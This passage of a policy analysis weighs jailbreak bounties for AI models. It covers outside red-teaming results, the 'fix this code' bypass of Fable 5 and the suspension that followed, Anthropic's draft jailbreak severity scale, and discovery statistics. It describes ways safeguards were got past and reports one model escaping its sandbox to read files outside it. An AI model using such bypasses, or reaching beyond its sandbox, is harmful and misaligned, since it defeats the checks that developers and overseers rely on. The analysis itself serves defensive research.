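The firms' lack of success is encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on what they were looking for and how skilled they are. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained. A firm could have found lesser jailbreaks without changing the reported result. The firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, but OpenAI doesn't mention showing them the monitoring model's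 reasoning, which it had shared for GPT-5.6.

Jailbreak testing by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.5 once and GPT-5.6 in every round, would have been harder to withstand. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak tests doesn't mention a round by AISI, although AISI did test the model's behaviour in simulated hacking exercises. If AISI had spent a week on Astra's safeguards and found nothing, that would have been much stronger evidence of progress than the four firms' result.

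SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did test the safeguarded model with a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got through. SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that such answers vary a lot in how dangerous they are, so this is not a count of usable recipes for weapons. But the share of harmless requests that the system allowed also fell, from 99 to 95.3 per cent.

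OpenAI's internal figures suggest a larger improvement. Without its classifiers, Astra resisted 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59 per cent. For high-risk biology, the figure rose from 5.8 to 97.3 per cent. This comparison favours Astra because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to break its earlier models. However, half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise them.

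Outside testers can also find weaknesses unrelated to jailbreaks. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Testers who looked only for forbidden answers could easily have missed it.

None of these results covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the leading public models by December 2026. Their predecessors' good scores are some reason for optimism, but a new version can be safer in one area and no better in the rest, as happened with Grok.

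### Invited experts and ordinary customers

AISI's results are better evidence for the pledge's first claim, that weaknesses can survive good testing, than for its second, that outsiders can find them. The people who broke GPT-5.6 were experts working with the developer, who could see why the safeguards had blocked a message and adjust their next attempt. A bounty hunter with an ordinary account would see only a refusal and might get banned for persisting. An attack that took AISI six hours might take a bounty hunter months, or they might never find it.

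AISI's work also falls under the pledge's first commitment, whereas a bounty is supposed to catch what invited experts miss. Testing that directly would require offering the public a reward for breaking a model that AISI had examined and OpenAI had repaired.

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closer to what a bounty hunter could achieve. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces and had no inside information about the safeguards. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, though the researchers still needed expertise to adapt and combine them, and software to run the attacks in bulk. For these two models, at least, outsiders could find serious weaknesses at a modest cost.

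It is less clear whether payment would have made a difference. FAR.AI exists to test AI systems, and it gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publishing, so it may not need a bounty to look for weaknesses or report them. An independent hacker might need one. With a toolkit like FAR.AI's, a hacker could expect to spend less than $300 to find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even a small reward would cover that. The same approach would cost more than $14,000 per jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming there was one to find, so a hacker would need a much larger reward or a better method.

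## The Fable 5 suspension and which weaknesses count as significant

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. But in June 2026, what seems to have been a much narrower bypass led the US government to impose export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers for nearly three weeks. Nobody disputed that the bypass got answers out of the model, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious that was. The pledge's premise also depends on how serious a weakness must be to count as significant, because hardly anyone doubts that trivial weaknesses survive testing.

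### The testing before launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave only a small group of trusted organisations access to it. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, or almost anything about biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

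According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model. Anthropic's launch announcement also describes a bounty in which outsiders attacked the classifiers for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner asked Fable 5 for help planning cyberattacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and evading defences. The partner tried each request plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model never complied.

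The one warning sign was that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The institute had broken every system covered by its 2025 report, so it may just have run out of time.

The clean result also covered only universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said that narrow ones existed for every safeguard in the industry, that someone would probably find a universal one eventually, and that perfect resistance was probably "not currently possible for any model provider". It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch attackers by monitoring use. It stores all traffic on the model for 30 days for this monitoring. A narrow bypass therefore didn't contradict the test results, but it raised the question of whether Anthropic was right to tolerate them in a model this capable.

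### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked her to review a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

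A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same request to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris doesn't mention such code, but both may be describing the same output, since a script that tests a patch usually has to try the attack that the patch should stop.

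According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

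The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

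### The government's reasons

The letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic, so the best evidence of the government's reasoning is what officials and advisers said afterwards. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest account in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and said that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated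 as a cyberweapon.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's account of a 90-minute ultimatum without details, unless the earlier talks on Friday had covered them. Neither side has published a full record of those talks.

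An administration official also said that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That partly answers Anthropic's complaint that applying the same standard to every company would halt practically all new releases, because the government meant to apply it only to models at or above the level of Mythos. But Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

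The administration may have had other motives. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision. The suspension alone is therefore poor evidence that the bypass was dangerous.

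### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with other models, to which it gave the tasks in Amazon's report. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration exploit. If so, these particular answers gave an attacker nothing that several other models would not have provided.

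Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. In her view, finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is the most valuable thing a model can do for people who defend software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for an end to the controls and said Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at such work. By Moussouris's account, the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found. Moussouris had read the report, which makes her assessment much better informed, although Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

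The comparison is also limited because the flaws were already known, and Anthropic called those it had seen relatively simple. A task that every model can do doesn't show what the strongest model does better. The worry is that "fix this code" might also have worked on software with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published account doesn't mention testing it on harder code.

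Anthropic judged the bypass by what had come out of the model, while the government judged it by what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The same bypass can be harmless by the first measure and alarming by the second. Settling which applies would take a test that neither side has described. It would repeat the same request on progressively harder code, using Mythos 5 as the reference for what a model without safeguards can find.

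Anthropic's verdict that the Amazon finding was routine defensive work also doesn't fully fit its own rules. In a later post, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The list makes an exception for finding flaws when other widely available models can do the same, but not for writing exploits. By that list, the safeguards should have stopped the one demonstration exploit, however ordinary it was.

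The case only partly supports the pledge's premise. A weakness remained after thousands of hours of red-teaming, and outsiders found it within two days of launch with a three-word request. On the published evidence, though, it was not serious. Amazon's researchers were also not typical outsiders, since Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and did not need a reward.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

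To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The figure is only partial evidence against that prediction, because it covers one known technique and doesn't measure how the classifier handles a new wording.

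She had also predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic largely agrees. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. At launch, the safeguards as a whole intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests as well as ambiguous and clearly harmful ones. It calls this band of probably innocent requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier's mistakes will then mostly fall within the margin, where they do little damage. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets requests within the margin past the classifiers, and it rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

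The margin hinders defenders, while attackers can use something else. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos and must use a weaker model whenever the classifier flags a request.

The fix may not deprive attackers of much. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier mainly redirects requests to another model that can fulfil them. The fix makes more sense as protection against a case the comparison didn't cover, where the same request leads Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

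The government's view of the old safeguards is also unclear. The Commerce Department issued the export controls, but testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised both the old safeguards and the new ones.

### Claims of broader jailbreaks

Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the method used several AI agents to write prompts and, according to Pliny, produced useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. That range would suggest a nearly universal jailbreak.

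Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. The company said Pliny had used prompts to get past the model's refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. SecurityWeek published both accounts but no independent test of either. Pliny's screenshots could therefore show a real weakness in the model's refusal training without showing that anyone could get dangerous help.

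0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreaks of many developers' models, made a more measurable claim. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from the company's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall credits Anthropic with real progress but expects the count to rise, because the suspension cut the testing short. The post doesn't describe what the 11 unlocked or claim that any was universal, and 0DIN sells a tool for scanning models with known attacks, so it benefits if customers worry about them. (Hall also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the suspension, though Anthropic and Axios both trace it to Amazon's report.)

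When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. AISI's unfinished attack remains the best public evidence that one may exist.

### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne to collect reports. The scale has four axes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows.

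| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or models can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability only | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
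| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A developer may raise the calculated level, for instance because no fix is possible soon or because the jailbreak combines dangerously with another one, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

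Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 if common tutorials already contain it.

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used Java software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model behaves the same way and gives the same answer today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

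### Weak points in the scale

The comparison with existing tools makes sense because an attacker who can get the same help from a free model doesn't need the jailbreak. Fixing it therefore prevents little harm and may hinder defenders considerably. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also predicts that some advanced abilities will become commonplace among defenders.

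But the comparison makes a developer's score depend on its competitors. If one company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models get lower severity scores, even though nobody's safeguards have improved. A developer could also delay scoring a serious report until the rest of the industry caught up, and then score it as harmless. Each score should at least include a date and a list of the models used for comparison, so that others can see what has changed.

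The score depends just as much on the initial judgment of capability gain. Applied to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the scale gives CJS-0, because several other models could do the same. Sacks would have scored capability gain much higher, since he believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. A zero on capability gain ends the calculation, so the other axes cannot correct for this disagreement. The scale would not have given the two sides a way to settle their dispute in June, though it would have helped them state it more clearly.

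0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scale, from 0 to 10. Up to four points depend on the share of developers and models that a jailbreak affects, up to three on how flexibly it works across subjects, and up to three on how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every model tested gets all four points for reach, but on Anthropic's scale the same fact can reduce the severity to zero if all those models give equally useful help. 0DIN's approach suits ranking techniques that threaten the whole industry, while Anthropic's suits deciding whether one model adds to the danger.

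Secrecy also lowers a technique's score, because Anthropic gives it zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. That is a reasonable estimate of the immediate risk, but if a company tied bounty payments to the scale, a finder who reported privately could earn less than one whose technique had leaked.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, and the draft assigns no outside body to check the scores. The rule against lowering a score constrains the developer only after it has chosen the four numbers. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has seen companies make such judgements from the outside. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, set the timetable for fixes on their own and don't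 guarantee to act.

Having the government score weaknesses instead would not clearly be better, given the doubts about its motives in June. An independent scorer would need access to the model without its safeguards to tell how much more a bypass might have unlocked. Anthropic has promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which would at least let someone else try to estimate this.

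In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for ordinary software flaws, and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the industry may be converging on a common vocabulary, though model developers are again the ones writing it.

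Anthropic's scale also covers only hacking. It could not rate a jailbreak that helped someone make a nerve agent, and the classifiers it accompanies do not cover fraud without malware. The scale also does not cover weaknesses that need no jailbreak, such as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o and the flaw that Mythos 5.1 used to read files outside its sandbox.

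## Why more and different searchers find more weaknesses

A team quickly finds the weaknesses that suit its methods and finds the rest more and more slowly, while a newcomer with different methods can quickly find some that the team missed. Researchers have studied this effect in ordinary software. It may explain why Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass when earlier testers didn't, although Amazon's team may just have been luckier. The case for a bounty depends on how large the effect is.

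### Weaknesses as species

An ecologist catching insects in a rainforest sees the common species within hours and may never see the rarest. Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that software testers face the same problem, and applied ecologists' statistics to it. Each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the insect's species. For an AI model, each successful attack could count as a capture, and each method of attack that works as a species.

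Suppose that one trial by a certain tester exposes weakness i with probability pᵢ, and that trials are independent. After n trials, the tester should expect to have found

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

weaknesses, where the sum runs over all the weaknesses that exist. Each term is the chance that at least one of the n trials exposes that weakness. If one weakness turns up once in 10 trials, another once in 100, another once in 1,000 and so on, the tester will need about ten times as many trials for each further find. The curve of finds against effort climbs steeply and then flattens, although the later weaknesses may be just as harmful as the early ones.

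A tester on the flat part of the curve wants to know whether to carry on. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next capture will be a new species as

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of captures. If many species have turned up only once, new ones are probably still arriving often. For example, if a red team has made 40 successful attacks, and six of them used methods that worked only that once, there is about a 15 per cent chance (6/40) that the next success will use a new method. That is the chance per success. If the team needed 10,000 attempts to get its 40 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new method is only six in 10,000.

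The estimate also applies when testing finds no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of discovering an error is then at most the chance of discovering any new behaviour, because an error would be a new behaviour. To use this on a language model, though, someone would have to sort its harmless answers into kinds, and no natural list of kinds exists.

Böhme tried the method on a program that reads images, running a fuzzer, which feeds software randomly altered inputs, for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes through the program had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million, and Böhme estimated that the fuzzer had covered 98 per cent of the routes it could ever reach. Six more days added only two percentage points, and the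 program never crashed. The early estimates were rough, since the figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400 routes, but by the end of the week the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

With AI models, the estimate also depends on who sorts the methods. If that person counts three of the red team's six unusual methods as variants of methods seen before, the estimate falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent. Red-teamers also tend to repeat what has just worked, which adds more examples of familiar methods and makes the search look more complete than it is.

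More basically, the estimate covers only what the same searcher can reach. Böhme's figures apply to the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Similarly, a team that writes all its attacks in English could reach a Good–Turing estimate close to zero without learning anything about attacks in Zulu.

### The cost of searching harder in the same way

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how fast the returns fall by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in a fixed time, a tester had to multiply the number of machines for each additional flaw.

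Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical month of testing at Google. The company has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical ones. Once it has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. The researchers simulated extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs. This assumes the machines cooperate perfectly, so real testing would probably need more of them.

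This exponential growth in the number of machines needed arises when a few flaws are common and a great many are rare. Extra machines would help much more if only one flaw remained, or if all the remaining flaws were equally easy to find. Nobody has established which of these patterns the weaknesses of a large language model follow.

Practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk objected that the difficulty of finding a flaw is not fixed. For instance, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its input can cover more of a program with a fraction of the computing power. The probability pᵢ therefore depends on both the weakness and the searcher. In the paraphrasing experiment by Angell and colleagues, a searcher who happened on the right wording would have needed only a few attempts, instead of the millions needed when repeating the original.

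GPT-5.6 may be a larger example, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's huge automated search had missed. Their skill and privileged access also helped, so we can't tell from this case how much of their success came from using a different approach. But if anything like Böhme and Falk's rule applies, running OpenAI's search for twice as long would have been a poor substitute for their work.

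A single team can get some of the same benefit by searching more widely. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* presents evidence that teams of bug hunters do better when they search breadth-first, looking across many targets before going deep into any of them.

### Estimating what two teams have both missed

When two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release a first catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

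Suppose that a company's own testers find 30 weaknesses and outsiders find 20, of which 10 are the same. The outsiders found 10 of the insiders' 30, or one third. If they also found one third of all the weaknesses there are, their 20 finds are a third of the total, which must be 60:

30 × 20 / 10 = 60

Together the teams found 40 different weaknesses, so about 20 remain. This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap between their findings, as the table shows for the same two teams.

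| Found by both teams | Different weaknesses found | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 120 | 75 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 15 | 35 | 40 | 5 |

Chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. With an overlap of 10, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 40 to 77 for the total number of weaknesses, so the teams may have found anywhere from about half of them to all of them.

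Shared habits distort the estimate more than chance does, because they consistently push it down. If both teams start with the same jailbreaks from the same online forums, they will find many of the same weaknesses. An overlap of 15 instead of 10 would cut the estimate of what remains from 20 to five, even though the model would be no safer. There may also be weaknesses that neither team would look for. If the model had 40 more that appeared only in languages nobody on either team spoke, the teams would still find 30 and 20 with an overlap of 10, and would conclude that 20 remained when the true number was 60.

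This problem affects more than capture–recapture. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* argued that most models of how people discover software flaws were theoretically unsound, and singled out the assumption that discoveries are independent of each other.

The error can also go the other way. Developers normally fix what their own testers find before outsiders get access, so the two groups' findings barely overlap. A bounty that pays only for new weaknesses also reduces the overlap, because hunters have no reason to report a weakness the company already knows about. To get a usable estimate, a developer would have to let both teams attack the same version without talking to each other, and pay the outsiders for duplicates too.

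The example with the missing languages also shows why a new kind of searcher can help more than extra hours. Neither team would find those 40 weaknesses even with another year, but a native speaker of one of the languages might find several on the first day. Outsiders are not automatically useful, though, because a thousand hunters who all paste in the same public jailbreak will find almost nothing that the first one didn't.

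### Many hunters and a few persistent ones

Software bounties can test this theory on people instead of machines. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws.

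Individual researchers ran out of finds much faster. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find fell as k to the power −1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times rarer than a first. Across all 35 programmes, a tenth find was only about 11 times rarer. Rewards rose for later finds, but within a single programme they didn't rise fast enough to offset the falling odds. Researchers could therefore expect to earn more by moving on to another company's software once they had used up their best ideas.

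Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an earlier theory that each person finds what their particular skills and mindset allow, then gets stuck. In their view, researchers complement one another, so no permanent team can replace a changing crowd. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new researchers and less into keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to recruit employees, since that could discourage hunters who didn't want or expect a job. They also think invitation-only programmes have a harder task because selection shrinks the pool of researchers.

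In fuzzing, doubling the machines added a roughly constant number of flaws, while doubling the number of bounty hunters roughly doubled the finds. But Böhme and Falk varied the effort on the same software, whereas Maillart and colleagues compared different companies. A large company with sprawling software will attract more hunters and have more flaws for them to find, so the exponent of 1.10 doesn't show that any one company could double its finds by doubling its crowd. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on how many hours people spent searching.

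Maillart and colleagues' other results suggest that it is hard to keep a crowd of hunters searching. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined. Whenever the time since launch grew tenfold, the rate of discovery fell to about 40 per cent of what it had been. For each new programme that opened in a given month, each existing one tended to receive one or two fewer reports, so AI companies that all open bounties at once may be competing for the same people. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing hunters back by temporarily raising rewards when a product changes substantially. For an AI company, the obvious time to do this is when it releases a new model.

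### What software bounties cost

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known comparison of bounties with hiring, examined the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for Firefox (SiliconANGLE, *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers*, 2013).

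Google paid an average of about $1,160 per bounty, or $193,000 a year. A company might have hired one or two security engineers for that sum, but together they would have had to find 167 eligible flaws a year to match the bounty hunters. According to SecurityWeek, the study concluded that bounties were anywhere from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. The range is so wide because the estimate depends on guesses about what an employee would have found.

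The typical recipient in either programme had earned only one reward, which fits the theory that crowds work well because many people each have one good idea. It also means that few people could live on the income. Part of the apparent saving comes from unpaid searching, because the company pays hunters only for results. An employee still earns a salary in a month without a find, whereas a hunter must either enjoy the work or expect a prize large enough to cover such months. The comparison also leaves out the staff time needed to triage every report, including the worthless ones.

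Sridhar and Ng (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a large private HackerOne dataset. They used instrumental variables, a statistical technique for separating causation from correlation, and found evidence that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked in HackerOne's data science department, and HackerOne sells bounties, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

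Paying hunters for each flaw they find gets more expensive as the easy flaws run out. In the programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, the total paid grew as the number of rewards to the power 1.27, so ten times as many rewards cost about 19 times as much. The researchers questioned whether companies could sustain this in the long run. But if hunters demand more for each find, the company has some evidence that its product has become harder to break.

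### What an unclaimed reward reveals

The price of a find can measure a product's strength. A rational hunter starts searching only if

q × R > c

where R is the reward, q the chance of being the first to find a qualifying weakness, and c the cost of the search. For a reward of $20,000 and a one in ten chance, the search is worth up to $2,000, or 20 hours for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour. If somebody claims the reward, the company learns that at least one person could find a weakness at a price worth paying. If nobody claims it for a year, the cost of finding one may be higher than the reward.

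Two security economists, Ozment and Schechter, each proposed a market based on this idea. Their paper *Milk or Wine* (2006) describes Schechter's earlier proposal for a market in reports of undiscovered flaws, where prices would approximate the labour cost of finding one and buyers could compare products. Ozment had proposed an auction instead. In the version that Maillart and colleagues describe, the reward rises steadily from a low starting point until someone claims it, and only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A hunter who has already found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but a rival may claim it first. This risk pushes the final price towards the real cost of finding the flaw.

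An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence than a claimed one because it has several possible explanations. Hunters may not know about the reward, may dislike its terms, or may think the company will dispute their findings. Someone may have found a weakness and sold it elsewhere for more. Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006 that a black market in previously undiscovered flaws had emerged and the organisations buying them did not share their prices.

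The signal becomes much more useful if the company also publishes how long people searched. Anthropic did this for its Fable 5 bounty, in which over 1,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. If searchers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule of three would exclude a rate above one per 333 hours with 95% confidence. At $100 an hour, finding one would cost searchers like these more than $33,000 on average. A more skilled group could find one for much less.

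### Whether fixing a few flaws makes anyone safer

Finding more weaknesses doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked what society gains when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that attackers don't know about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix. But publication also reveals the flaw to every attacker, and many users are slow to install fixes. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it independently.

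Let pᵣ be the probability of that rediscovery, C_pub the damage after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv the extra damage while only a few attackers know about it. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

pᵣ × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for instance, pᵣ, the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw, must exceed 80 per cent. Rescorla argued that it may be far lower. If a program contains 10,000 flaws and people will find only 500 of them, at random, in its lifetime, the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular one is at most about 5 per cent.

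Rescorla tried to estimate how many software flaws remain by checking whether the rate at which people reported them fell over time. A falling rate would suggest that fewer were left to find. Data from a public database of software flaws showed very little sign of a decline. On the most favourable reading, half the flaws in a program would still be undiscovered after 2.5 years, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

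The weakest assumption in Rescorla's argument is that flaws are discovered at random. A correspondent on a security mailing list objected that, in long experience, the bugs one person finds are very much the ones others find too. Rescorla conceded that how often this happens was an open question. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes a later estimate by the research organisation RAND that about 5.7 per cent of secret flaws are found by someone else each year, and that such flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average. Over that period the chance of rediscovery would be about a third. By Rescorla's formula, disclosure would then be worthwhile only if secret attacks did more than twice as much damage as public ones.

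This debate complicates the argument that diverse searchers are best. Outsiders who think exactly like the developer's staff will find nothing new, while those who think unlike anyone else will find weaknesses that the developer missed but that attackers are also unlikely to find. A bounty therefore prevents the most harm when its hunters differ from the developer's testers and resemble the model's attackers.

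Ozment and Schechter replied to Rescorla with better data. The database Rescorla used often left out old versions of software, which could make old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code to the date it was introduced. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws, leaving roughly 42 undiscovered.

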